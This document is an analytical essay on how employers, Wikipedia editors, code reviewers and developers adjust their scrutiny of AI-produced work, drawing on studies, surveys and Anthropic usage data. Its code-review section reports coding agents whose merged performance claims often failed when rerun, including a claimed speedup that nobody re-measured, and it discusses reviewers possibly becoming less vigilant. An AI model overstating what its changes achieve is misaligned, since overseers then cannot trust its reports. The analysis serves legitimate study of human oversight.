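Suppose half of all applicants are good workers. Before AI, 60% of the good workers and 15% of the weak ones send tailored letters, so 80% of tailored letters come from good workers. With AI, 90% of the good workers and 80% of the weak ones send them, so only 53% of tailored letters come from good workers. An employer who wants to be at least 70% sure that an applicant is a good worker could once rely on a tailored letter, but now she needs more evidence. If good reviews are three times as common among good workers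 as among weak ones, a tailored letter and good reviews together make her 77% sure. She rejects some letters she would have accepted before, but her standard is still 70%.

Her response also hurts good workers who write their own letters. She can't tell their letters from the AI ones, so she is only 53% sure of them too. A newcomer without reviews has no easy way to raise her confidence.

Cui and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 70% for letters written with the site's tool and by 36% for letters written without it. ChatGPT probably wrote some of the second group, so the drop for letters that people wrote entirely by themselves may have been smaller. The larger drop for the tool's letters suggests that employers recognized some of them. Employers may have disliked AI letters or concluded that they revealed little about the worker, but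 the records don't show which.

A worker's effort could still matter after the tool arrived. Workers sent more than three-quarters of the tool's letters within a minute of generating them. Those who spent about three minutes longer editing a draft had a 0.29 percentage point higher chance of an offer, a large difference when the average chance was 0.44%. They may have spent longer on jobs that suited them, so the editing itself may not have raised their chances.

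### Whether employers were right to discount letters

Tailoring in cover letters became a worse guide to performance after ChatGPT's release. Before then, workers with better-tailored letters were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating, but Galdin and Silbert found no reliable link afterwards. The later sample has only 1,659 hires, so a link up to about half as strong as before remains possible. It is therefore unclear whether employers who still paid extra for tailoring were making a mistake.

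Employers can keep the same standard and still hire less able workers. Galdin and Silbert simulated the pre-ChatGPT market as if cover letters had contained no information. In the simulation, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Reputation was a poor substitute because, they estimated, it and workers' other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs that employers filled or workers completed in the months after the tool's launch, but this doesn't show how well workers did those jobs.

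The discount appeared within a month of the tool's launch, so it did not require long exposure to AI letters. Cui and colleagues found a larger change among experienced employers, who had hired someone in the same job categories during the three months before the launch. These employers cut the weight they gave to tailoring by 51%, compared with 28% for the others. But their experience predated the tool, and they had put more weight on tailoring to begin with (0.049 against 0.036). Afterwards, both groups gave it a weight of about 0.025, so the experienced employers ended up no more skeptical than the others.

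Neither study tracked whether individual employers' judgments changed over time. In Galdin and Silbert's sample, the average employer posted fewer than two jobs in each period, so the employers before and after ChatGPT were largely different people. Someone who hires once gets little feedback on whether a good letter was followed by good work.

### Wikipedia's rules on AI text

Wikipedia's volunteer editors lost a similar signal when AI made plausible text easy to produce. In Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), an account of a panel discussion, longtime editor Sage Ross explains that editors used to judge how far to trust a contributor by whether the writing was coherent and showed familiarity with the subject. Unlike most employers, editors can check the work itself by looking up its sources, but this takes time.

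AI text was already spreading on Wikipedia when editors first debated what to do about it. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff ran two AI detectors on new pages and found a marked increase in AI text compared with pages from before GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. In 2023, editors considered a ban but decided it would be too harsh, since some of them found AI useful.

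In August 2025, Wikipedia editors adopted a rule for quickly deleting some AI-generated articles. Deleting an article normally requires a seven-day discussion, as heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* explains. The new rule lets an administrator skip the discussion if an AI-generated page shows clear signs that nobody checked it, such as plainly false references or a leftover phrase in which the chatbot addresses its user. Stylistic habits, such as overusing the word "moreover", are not enough by themselves. The case for the rule was largely about time, and 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* quotes the argument that editors need to delete bogus articles as quickly as people can generate them.

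Three months later, editors adopted a guideline against using language models to write new articles from scratch. This time, the reason they gave was quality. They wrote that the models can be useful but "are not good at creating entirely new Wikipedia articles" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

On March 20, 2026, Wikipedia editors extended their ban on AI text to existing articles. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors. Contributors may still accept a model's suggestions for improving their own writing if the model adds no content, and they may use AI to translate from other Wikipedias. German Wikipedia had banned AI-generated articles in February, with almost two-thirds of participants in favor, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

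Editors had two reasons for the March ban. The official one, given in Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models, is that AI text often violates the site's content policies. Ross thinks current models can get facts right and suggest relevant sources, but usually fail to match a particular claim to a source that supports it. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes an AI-written passage in an article about a beetle. The passage cited real German and French publications that were off topic, and the French one was about a different organism. The other reason was workload. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes a complaint that reports about AI were overwhelming editors.

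### Removing edits without reading them

Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content applies to people with a history of using AI who are now blocked or inactive. If some of a person's edits are very likely AI-generated, editors may undo, without review, that person's other edits that fit the same timing and pattern. Anyone may restore an edit, but only after checking all its content and sources.

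Such a rule can make sense even if editors' idea of a good edit hasn't changed. Suppose that checking an edit takes half an hour, and that 20 of 100 suspected AI edits are sound, compared with 80 of 100 human edits. Checking either group would take 50 hours, which is two and a half hours per sound AI edit but less than 40 minutes per sound human edit. Volunteers with limited time might reasonably check only the human edits, even though they would discard 20 sound AI edits. Maintainers of open-source software face a similar problem with AI-written bug reports.

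Wikipedia editors still don't treat suspicion alone as proof. 林 reports that even a very high score from an AI detector is not a valid reason for quick deletion, partly because detectors make mistakes. Since September 2026, English Wikipedia's editing software has warned people when they paste in text that contains traces of a chatbot. This may stop some AI text before anyone has to review it.

The rules became stricter while the models were improving, so a decline in the models' quality can't explain the change. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, said in June 2026 that newer models invent facts less often, though he still called the problem "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). But the text submitted to Wikipedia could still get worse if better models attract more careless or dishonest contributors. Ross points out that people promoting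 a product or cause once had to work to imitate the site's neutral tone, and can now have AI do it on a large scale.

The rules are also weak evidence of whether individual editors became stricter. When editors adopted the quick-deletion rule, Ellia Lebleu, a co-founder of a volunteer project that cleans up AI text, said the vast majority of them already opposed AI content. They had disagreed about how to deal with it, and early attempts at broad rules had failed. The rules may therefore have become stricter because editors found measures they could agree on, without many of them changing their opinion of AI writing.

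The editors who discussed the March 2026 ban were also self-selected, so they may not represent the many others who review articles. Wikipedia's policy discussions are public and signed, so a researcher could compare what the same people wrote in 2023, 2025 and 2026. That would show their opinions of AI text but not how they judge actual articles.

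## Reviewers of AI-written code over seven months

Many open-source projects keep their code on the website GitHub. To propose a change, a programmer opens a pull request, which shows the change line by line. Reviewers can approve it, request changes or just comment, and they can attach comments to particular lines. Someone with permission then merges the change into the project or closes the request. A pull request may be reviewed several times as the programmer revises the code.

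In 2025, coding agents began opening pull requests in large numbers. These AI systems take a task described in plain language, edit the code, run tests and submit the result. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) introduced AIDev, a dataset of 456,535 of these pull requests. A larger version, described in *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), contains 932,791 from five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. It runs to August 1, 2025, and also includes the reviews and comments for the 33,596 pull requests in projects with more than 100 GitHub stars. Each review has a name and a date, so researchers can follow one person's decisions over months.

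### Four hundred repeat reviewers

*Habituation at the Gate*, published by Yu and colleagues in June 2026, studied the 400 human reviewers, out of 2,494 in its dataset, who had reviewed agents' pull requests at least ten times. Together they had written 11,429 reviews. The share of reviews that were approvals rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half, a change very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 10⁻⁶). Of the 400 reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so.

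Yu and colleagues also sorted the reviews into ten groups by how experienced the reviewer was at the time. The table compares the first and last groups.

| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Commented only | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in inline comments per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

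The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 hours in the later half.

Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload best explains these results. They argue that reviewers who had learned to trust the agents would approve more often but inspect the code just as closely, whereas these reviewers also commented less. They attribute the longer delays to a backlog rather than more careful reading. But they had no measure of the code's quality, and acknowledge that more approvals would be reasonable if the agents improved.

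The rise of 14.5 points between the first and last tenths overstates the typical change, because it compares the two extremes. Approval averages 29.3% across the first five tenths and 36.7% across the last five, close to the result for the halves. The tenths may also contain different mixes of people. If Yu and colleagues sorted reviews by each reviewer's running count, only people who had written dozens of reviews could appear in the last tenth. Lenient reviewers may do more reviews, so approval could then rise from one tenth to the next without anyone becoming more lenient. Comparing the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews avoids this problem, and shows a rise of 6.1 points when every reviewer is given equal weight.

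The fall in change requests is also uncertain. The paper reports the same fall, from 11.2% to 5.6%, between the two halves and between the first and last tenths. The ten groups imply about 8.9% for the earlier half and 6.7% for the later one, a fall of a quarter instead of a half.

### Approvals per review

These rates count reviews, not pull requests, so an approval rate of 30% does not mean that reviewers rejected 70% of the agents' work. A reviewer who comments on each pull request in two reviews and approves it in a third has an approval rate of 33%. If she later comments in only one review before approving, her rate rises to 50%, even though she approved every pull request in both periods. The agent may have needed less correction, or she may have started putting all her comments in one review.

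Results for individual agents make this explanation plausible. Yu and colleagues report the following changes between the earlier and later halves.

| Agent | Reviewers | Approval rate, earlier half | Change in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 241 | 28.1% | +9.1 | +5.8 to +12.3 |
| Devin | 95 | 33.0% | +3.8 | −0.8 to +8.3 |
| Codex | 51 | 35.5% | +1.8 | −6.4 to +9.6 |
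| Cursor | 18 | 39.8% | −1.4 | −14.8 to +10.3 |

Only Copilot's rise is clearly distinguishable from zero. Yet Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, found no upward trend in the share of Copilot's pull requests that projects merged. Their sample came from the same dataset, and Copilot's pull requests averaged 4.94 reviews each, against 1.39 for Codex. If projects kept merging the same share of Copilot's work while more of the reviews were approvals, reviewers may have been reaching the same decisions in fewer rounds. But the samples differ, and Pinna and colleagues did not follow individual reviewers, so repeat reviewers could have become more lenient while stricter newcomers kept the overall share level.

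Copilot's pull requests in that sample begin in mid-May 2025, so many of the 400 reviewers probably had less than three months of exposure, although the data span seven months.

Devin was the only agent whose acceptance rate rose over time. Pinna and colleagues estimate that the rate rose by 0.77 percentage points a week over 32 weeks, from about 60% to 80%. It rose even as Devin took on more new features, which projects accept less often than documentation. Devin may have improved, or people may have learned what to ask of it.

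### Fewer comments and longer waits

The decline in commenting is the main evidence for habituation, but it may largely follow from the rise in approvals. Reviewers usually comment when they want something changed, so approvals tend to come with fewer comments. Suppose approvals had none at all. The 1.01 comments per review in the first tenth would then all belong to the 72.1% of reviews that were not approvals, which is 1.40 comments for each of those. If that number stayed the same while approvals rose to 42.4%, the average for all reviews would be

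1.40 × 0.576 = 0.81

The actual figure in the last tenth was 0.79. Even if reviewers had written as many comments as before whenever they withheld approval, the average would therefore have fallen by about 20%, compared with the 22% that Yu and colleagues observed. Some approvals come with comments, which makes this effect smaller. If approvals had 0.3 comments on average, the expected fall would be 14%.

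Yu and colleagues also found that reviewers whose approval rate rose the most had the largest drop in commenting, while those with a stable approval rate commented about as much as before. They see this as further evidence of declining effort. But approvals may just need fewer comments than other reviews, which would produce the same pattern. A better test would compare the number of comments on early and late approvals, and do the same separately for other reviews.

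The comments that reviewers did write stayed much the same. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, analyzed 10,104 inline comments from the same group of reviewers. The comments averaged 17.6 words in the first tenth and 17.5 in the last. They also stayed about as varied in vocabulary, as specific about the code and as likely to ask for something. Each reviewer's later comments differed in content from the earlier ones more than random shuffling would produce, but some difference is expected because people review different code in different months.

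This evidence doesn't rule out the possibility that reviewers paid less attention over time. A reviewer who skims may still write a good comment about the one problem she notices, and the records don't include the number of problems she missed.

The longer waits are even harder to interpret. They are measured from when someone opens the pull request, so a 13.5-hour wait could include only a few minutes of reading. An approval also tends to be the last review a pull request receives, so more approvals alone could lengthen the typical wait. Waits may also have grown for all code, whether written by agents or people. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that from May 2025 to early 2026 the median time to merge rose from about 20 minutes to two or three hours for agents' changes, and from about five hours to eight for people's.

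### The comparison with human code

To find out whether reviewers were becoming more lenient in general, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human pull requests in the same projects. These reviews came from 1,851 people, 728 of whom had also reviewed agents' work.

In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' work in 30.7% of reviews and human work in 37.8%. By June, approval of agents' work had risen by a little over 8 points, while approval of human work had fallen by almost 9 points to 29.1%. Agents went from 7.1 points behind to about 10 points ahead, a shift of about 17 points.

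The comparison makes it unlikely that reviewers became more lenient overall. But about half of the shift comes from the fall in approval of human code, which habituation to AI would not explain. Programmers may have begun giving their easier tasks to agents, leaving harder changes for people to write. Approval rates could then have shifted even if reviewers kept the same standards for both kinds of work.

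The human sample may also have changed over time. It contains 6,618 pull requests, close to the 6,628 in a human sample that Li and colleagues collected for the first version of AIDev, which ended on June 22, 2025. If the two samples are essentially the same, the July reviews covered only pull requests that had been open for more than a week, which were unlikely to be the easy ones. That would explain why human reviews dropped to 207 in July and the approval rate to 22.2%. June would have the same problem to a lesser extent.

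The mix of agents changed as well. In Pinna and colleagues' sample, all the pull requests from January came from Devin, while Copilot and Codex contributed most of those in June. Comparing January with June therefore means comparing reviews of one agent's work with reviews of several agents' work.

Tracking individuals would remove some of these problems, but only 26 reviewers had enough reviews of agents' code in both periods. The monthly figures instead compare a changing group of people at two points in time. Even if accurate, they show only how often reviewers approved each kind of code. Gaebler and Goel's work on discrimination suggests that to infer that reviewers held agents to a laxer standard, we would also need evidence that the agents' approved code turned out worse.

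### What calibration would look like

Reviewers who were calibrating their trust would become more lenient with agents and tasks with good track records. They would probably also check that work less closely, contrary to what Yu and colleagues assume, so the drop in comments is consistent with both calibration and habituation.

Habituated reviewers would approve more often whatever the agent's record. The approval rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations, just as it couldn't for the imaginary reviewer whose acceptance rate rose from 30% to 42%.

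In a further test, Yu and colleagues used each reviewer's number of past reviews and the date to predict her approvals. Approval rose with experience, after accounting for the date, in 65% of the 343 reviewers they could analyze, but it rose with the date in only 46%. If the agents had improved for everyone at once, the date should have mattered more. However, a reviewer's experience and the date always increase together, and the typical reviewer had only 17 reviews, which is little data for separating the two effects.

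The other test used people who had reviewed more than one agent. Their approval rates rose by similar amounts for Copilot (9.8 points), Codex (9.4) and Devin (8.7), which suggests that the reviewers had changed rather than any particular agent. But the estimates come from only 75 reviewer-agent pairs, and the approval rate for Cursor fell by 10.3 points. A general change in reviewers could also be calibration, since Biswas and colleagues found that people's impressions of an AI carry over from one task to another.

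Another explanation also fits both tests. The person who reviews an agent's code is often the one who gave it the task. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that in the average project, 40.1% of agents' merged pull requests had no human reviewer except the person who assigned the task. With practice, such people may write clearer instructions and stop giving the agent tasks it handles badly. The code they review would then get better as they gained experience, whichever agent they used and even if no agent had improved.

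For changes meant to speed up software, acceptance does follow an agent's record. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 such changes made by agents, taken from a later version of AIDev. Acceptance ranged from about a third where the agent had little or no track record in the project to 70% where it had a strong one. This fits calibration, but projects that find an agent useful are also more likely to keep using it, so the pattern could arise without reviewers changing their minds.

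Merged changes are also not necessarily good ones. In one example, Devin reported that it had cut the time for a slow calculation in a scheduling program from 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds. One maintainer suggested a stricter limit for the accompanying speed test, another approved the change, and the first maintainer merged it 1.1 hours after Devin opened it. Nobody reported measuring the improvement again.

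Qi and colleagues ran 30 merged changes to check such claims. Eighteen brought the promised improvement, three brought less, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the program behaved on inputs that its tests didn't cover. The claims held up for only six of 23 rejected changes. Reviewers may therefore have had some ability to tell good changes from bad, although the researchers selected and tested the merged and rejected changes differently.

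If nobody discovers that a merged change doesn't work, the reviewer will count it as a success and trust the agent more next time. It would be sensible for her to base her trust on the agent's record, but that record would be wrong. Her growing trust could look much like habituation, even if she read every line as carefully as before.

Approvals may have risen because the code improved, because reviewers lowered their standards or because they paid less attention. Running a sample of the changes that each reviewer approved and rejected, both early and late in the seven months, would help distinguish these explanations.

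### What reviewers say about their own standards

Reviewers in the 2025 data became more approving of AI code, but reviewers in a survey published in October 2026 said they were stricter with it. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries, recruiting some from projects in AIDev, and reported the results in two papers, *Plausible Is Not Enough* and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* Of the respondents, 64.9% said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human ones, and 10.9% said they trusted them more. Most (61.1%) said they required more evidence before approving AI code.

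Reviewers were also more likely to block AI code when they were in doubt. If part of a change was probably fine but they couldn't verify it in time, 19.4% would block a human's pull request and 43.9% would block an AI's. The most common reason to approve human code was that tests covered the risky behavior, while for AI code it was that the reviewer had personally reasoned through the critical cases.

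The table shows how many were likely to accept a change without asking for further explanation, assuming it had passed the project's automated checks.

| Type of change | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Additional tests | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Restructuring that should not alter behavior | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
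| Code that runs several tasks at once | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Complex new features | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

Rahman and colleagues consider these gaps upper bounds on the effect of AI authorship. The question about AI code always came after the one about human code, and it mentioned additional human explanation, which may have prompted people to ask for more.

The gap between human and AI code did not vary detectably with code-review experience (correlation 0.049, p = 0.455), but such experience is a poor measure of exposure to AI work. Nearly half the respondents had reviewed code for more than seven years, while agents had been opening pull requests in large numbers only since 2025. Someone with sixteen years of experience may have reviewed far fewer AI pull requests than a recent graduate.

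Survey respondents separately reported how many AI pull requests they had reviewed, and 49.4% had reviewed more than 40. Those who had reviewed more had a slightly smaller drop in trust for AI code, but the correlation was only −0.13 (p = 0.05), and a comparison of the exposure groups found no significant difference. In every group, the typical respondent rated AI code one point lower on a five-point scale. Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret, because people who trust AI code may choose to review more of it.

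Respondents were also asked which practices they had adopted or dropped since AI pull requests became common. Of the 200 who gave substantive answers, 62.5% said they now checked code more actively, for example by running it themselves. One no longer skimmed AI-written tests and now read them "with maximum scrutiny." These answers suggest that exposure had made some people stricter, but the wording of the question invites people to report changes, and people may not do what they say. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which labeling revisions as human or AI work had no clear effect on whether 385 developers accepted them.

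Reviewers could hold AI code to a stricter standard and still approve it more often. Agents' changes tend to be structurally simpler, according to Li and colleagues, so more of them might meet even a stricter standard. The survey also came out more than a year after the AIDev reviews ended, and reviewers may have become warier in between.

### Why studies of the same data disagree

Much of the research on how people review AI code uses AIDev, yet Agarwal and colleagues note that these studies disagree even on whether projects accept agents' pull requests more or less often than human ones. Li and colleagues found lower acceptance for agents' pull requests. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a similar result for Claude Code, from a comparison of pull requests by the same people in the same projects. But Agarwal and colleagues cite another analysis that found higher acceptance for Claude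 and Codex.

Some of the disagreement comes from which pull requests researchers count. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) gives Copilot an average acceptance rate of 45%, whereas Pinna and colleagues give 68%. Pinna and colleagues excluded pull requests that were still open and those on which nobody but the creator had commented. Suppose projects merged 45 of 100 pull requests, rejected 21 and left 34 open. The acceptance rate would be 45% with the open pull requests included and 68% without them. Excluding open pull requests could therefore account for the whole difference, though the studies may differ in other ways too.

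Researchers also disagree about who counts as a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues examined 2,860 projects from a different collection, *Agents in the Wild*. The table shows who reviewed merged pull requests in the average project.

| Human reviewers | Agents' pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
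| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

AI-written code appears to get more scrutiny than human code if the person who ran the agent counts as an independent reviewer, and less if that person counts as the author. Researchers could defend either choice. In the first case, 65.5% of agents' merged pull requests had independent review, compared with 48.0% of human ones. In the second, the figure for agents is 25.4%.

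Agarwal and colleagues also found that human review of agents' code became more common over time, which seems to contradict habituation. In mid-2025, more than half of agents' merged pull requests had received no human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12%, close to the 14% for human pull requests.

To explain such conflicting results, Agarwal and colleagues used language models to analyze 3,100 articles and online discussions in which programmers described their experience of code review. They used these accounts to build a theory that AI code affects reviewers in opposing ways. A larger volume of code leaves less time for each review, and polished code can make reviewers less vigilant, but unpredictable quality makes them more skeptical, so they read more closely. Which effect is stronger depends on the team, such as its rules about what a person must review. The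 theory is based on programmers' own accounts, and Agarwal and colleagues present it as something for others to test.

More frequent review could even produce a rise in approvals like the one Yu and colleagues found. Suppose a programmer writes 100 reviews of an agent's code, 30 of them approvals, and merges another 20 simple changes without review. Later, with a similar set of changes, she reviews everything and approves the 20 simple ones on first reading, giving 50 approvals in 120 reviews. Her approval rate has risen from 30% to 42% because she is checking more of the agent's work.

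## How developers supervise coding agents as they gain experience

A developer who runs a coding agent can supervise it while it works, as well as judge the finished code as a pull request reviewer does. She can make the agent ask permission before each action, such as editing a file or running a command, or she can let it act without asking while she watches and interrupts if it goes wrong.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracks both habits among users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, who signed up after September 19, 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted 5% of the agent's turns, and more experienced users interrupted around 9%. (A turn lasts from when the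 agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts.)

### Approving each step or stepping in

Developers can stop approving each action without lowering their standards. Suppose an agent takes 40 actions to add a feature, and two are mistakes. One developer reads all 40 requests and refuses those two. Another lets the agent run, notices the mistakes in the result and has the agent correct them. Both accept the same code, although the first developer approved 38 actions individually and the second approved none.

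The second approach is riskier when the agent does something irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions on its public API, which other companies use to build on Claude, appear irreversible, but a single one could do serious harm.

The rise in interruptions is evidence that experienced users keep watching the agent even when they turn on automatic approval. Anthropic interprets the rise as a shift from approving actions in advance to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary.

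Part of the rise may follow automatically from that change, however. Someone who approves each action can object by refusing a request, so she rarely needs to interrupt. Once she stops approving actions, the same objection counts as an interruption. If the change in approvals explained the whole rise, and all sessions had the same number of turns, users would have to interrupt 1% of turns when approving each step and 21% when not:

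0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%

The gap is large, so experienced users probably also interrupt more than newcomers who supervise the same way. Separate interruption rates for the two kinds of session would test this.

Users often interrupt agents for reasons other than objecting to the work. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, Claude classified 32% as users supplying missing technical context or corrections, and 17% as responses to the agent being slow, stuck or excessive. In another 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone. If the 32% share is the same at every level of experience, users supplied context or corrections in about 1.6% of turns at first and 2.9% later.

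Interruptions also don't show how many mistakes users missed, and users who approve every step aren't necessarily paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of Claude's plans. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may contain more to disagree with. In a later study, Anthropic found that testers caught fewer planted dangerous requests after many prompts. A developer who approves every action could therefore supervise less closely than one who interrupts occasionally.

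### Fewer interventions inside Anthropic

Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same period, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

This figure follows a company's sessions over time, while the rise in interruptions among users in general comes from comparing users with different amounts of experience, so the two may not conflict as they seem to. "Interventions" also probably include more than interruptions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that a typical session has about four turns. At that length, interrupting 9% of turns would mean roughly one interruption every three sessions.

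The internal figures are consistent with people stepping in less because the agent fails less often. But the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, while the intervention figure is an average over sessions. Claude also judged which tasks had succeeded, and if it relied partly on users' reactions, more lenient users would have made the agent look more successful.

The larger study gives some further evidence that delegating more isn't a sign of carelessness. The agent took about 12 actions per instruction from users whom Claude rated as experts in the task, compared with five for novices. Sessions with users rated intermediate or above ended in verified success, with evidence such as passing tests, 28–33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. But these ratings measure knowledge of the task, so an expert may have had little experience with AI.

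### Defaults, departures, harder tasks and better models

Claude Code's default setting at the time required users to approve each action. Some newcomers may have wanted automatic approval from the start but not known how to turn it on. Anthropic acknowledges this, though it also says the gradual rise in automatic approval suggests that trust builds steadily. The rise would also be gradual if people discovered the setting at different times. Anthropic began changing the default in August 2026, so later approval rates won't be comparable.

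Much of the change could also come from users quitting. If cautious users were more likely to quit, the rate would rise even if nobody changed their habits. Someone who signed up after September 19 and reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February must have averaged about five sessions a day, and such heavy users are unlikely to be typical.

If developers take on harder tasks as they gain experience, that could explain why they both use automatic approval more and interrupt more often. Approving every step is impractical when a task has hundreds of them, and a harder task gives the user more to correct. On Anthropic's public API, people had some involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones. In Claude Code, people interrupted more often when the task was more complex.

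The work people gave coding agents became more ambitious. Anthropic found that between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, and the estimated freelance price of the work in an average session rose by 27%. These figures cover all users, so they don't prove that individuals chose harder tasks as they gained experience, but they probably did.

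Better models are another possible cause, because a user's 750th session comes later than her first and may use a newer model. Anthropic's evidence against this is that the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October and January, without sudden jumps when new models came out. But users may take weeks to find out what a new model can do, which would smooth out any jump. The typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds throughout.

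Researchers could control for the last two explanations by comparing newcomers with experienced users who are using the same model for similar tasks on the same day. They would still have to follow individuals to account for those who quit.

Anthropic is also studying its own product and benefits commercially if people let agents do more. It argues that rules requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. That may be right, but outside researchers would need similar data to check it.

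The study also doesn't compare agents' work with human work. Developers normally review a colleague's finished change rather than approve each command, so a developer who stops approving an agent's every step is treating it more like a colleague. But her approval settings don't show whether she demands more or less of its code than of a colleague's.

### Developers' stated trust

While Claude Code users were giving their agent more freedom, surveyed developers said they trusted AI less than before. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has asked about AI in its annual survey since 2023. The table combines those survey results with 2023 trust figures from Tech Newsday's *Developers using ChatGPT to code, reveals Stack Overflow* and the 2026 usage figure from Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026).

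| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools | 44% | 62% | 79% | 83% |
| Trust their accuracy | 42% | 43% | 33% | New question |
| Distrust their accuracy | 27% | 30% | 46% | New question |
| Favorable toward using them | 77% | 72% | 60% | 62% |

The drop in trust in 2025 is probably smaller than it looks, because different groups answered the question each year. In 2023, the respondents were people who used AI tools or planned to (TechRepublic, *Stack Overflow's 2023 Developer Survey*). In 2024, the number of answers closely matches the number of current users (Stack Overflow, *2024 Developer Survey*). In 2025, nearly everyone answered, including the 21.5% who did not use AI (Stack Overflow, 2025).

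In the extreme case where all those nonusers distrusted AI, 42% of users would have trusted it and 31% would have distrusted it, almost exactly as in 2024. If 5% of nonusers trusted AI and 75% distrusted it, then 40% of users would have trusted it and 38% would have distrusted it. Trust among users would then have fallen by about three points instead of ten, and distrust would have risen by seven instead of fifteen.

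The fall in favorable views has the same problem, because the 2024 question went only to people who used AI or planned to, while the 2025 question also went to the 16% who did neither. If none of that 16% had a favorable view, then 71% of the others did, compared with 72% in 2024.

The 2025 results also seem to show that experienced developers trust AI less.

| Work experience | Use AI tools | Trust their accuracy | Distrust their accuracy |
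|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 years | 85% | 34% | 43% |
| 5–10 years | 83% | 33% | 46% |
| More than 10 years | 78% | 31% | 47% |

But experienced developers were also less likely to use AI. Assuming that no nonusers trusted it, about 40% of users did in each of the three groups. As in the survey of code reviewers, years of work are a poor measure of exposure to AI. How often people use it is a better one. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 71% of daily users had a favorable view of AI, compared with 62% of all respondents. Using AI may make people view it more favorably, or enthusiasts may use it more.

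The respondents changed from year to year as well. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that participation is voluntary and that Stack Overflow recruits respondents mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Roughly 90,000 people answered in 2023 and 30,903 in 2026. Programmers who now ask a chatbot their questions may no longer see the survey, which would make the remaining respondents look more skeptical.

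### Using a tool without trusting it

Even if trust did fall among users, use could have grown for several reasons. One is that the people who started using AI later may have been more skeptical. Suppose 62 of 100 developers use AI and 43% of those users trust it. If another 17 start using it, perhaps because their employers expect it, and only a fifth of them trust it, trust among users falls to 38% even though nobody has changed their mind.

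A developer can also benefit from a tool that is often wrong. If she needs 30 minutes to write a piece of code herself and five minutes to get and check an AI version, trying the AI saves time on average as long as it is right more than one time in six. Her estimate of its accuracy could fall from 80% to 60% and she would still have good reason to use it every day. If getting and checking the AI version took 20 minutes, it would have to be right more than two-thirds of the time.

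Developers often report AI mistakes that take time to check. In 2025, 66% complained of AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45% said that debugging AI code took more time. People who use AI more have more chances to discover such mistakes, so a fall in trust could mean that they are judging AI's reliability more accurately.

In 2026, developers could say when they trusted AI instead of only how much. Stack Overflow (2026) reports these answers:

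| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
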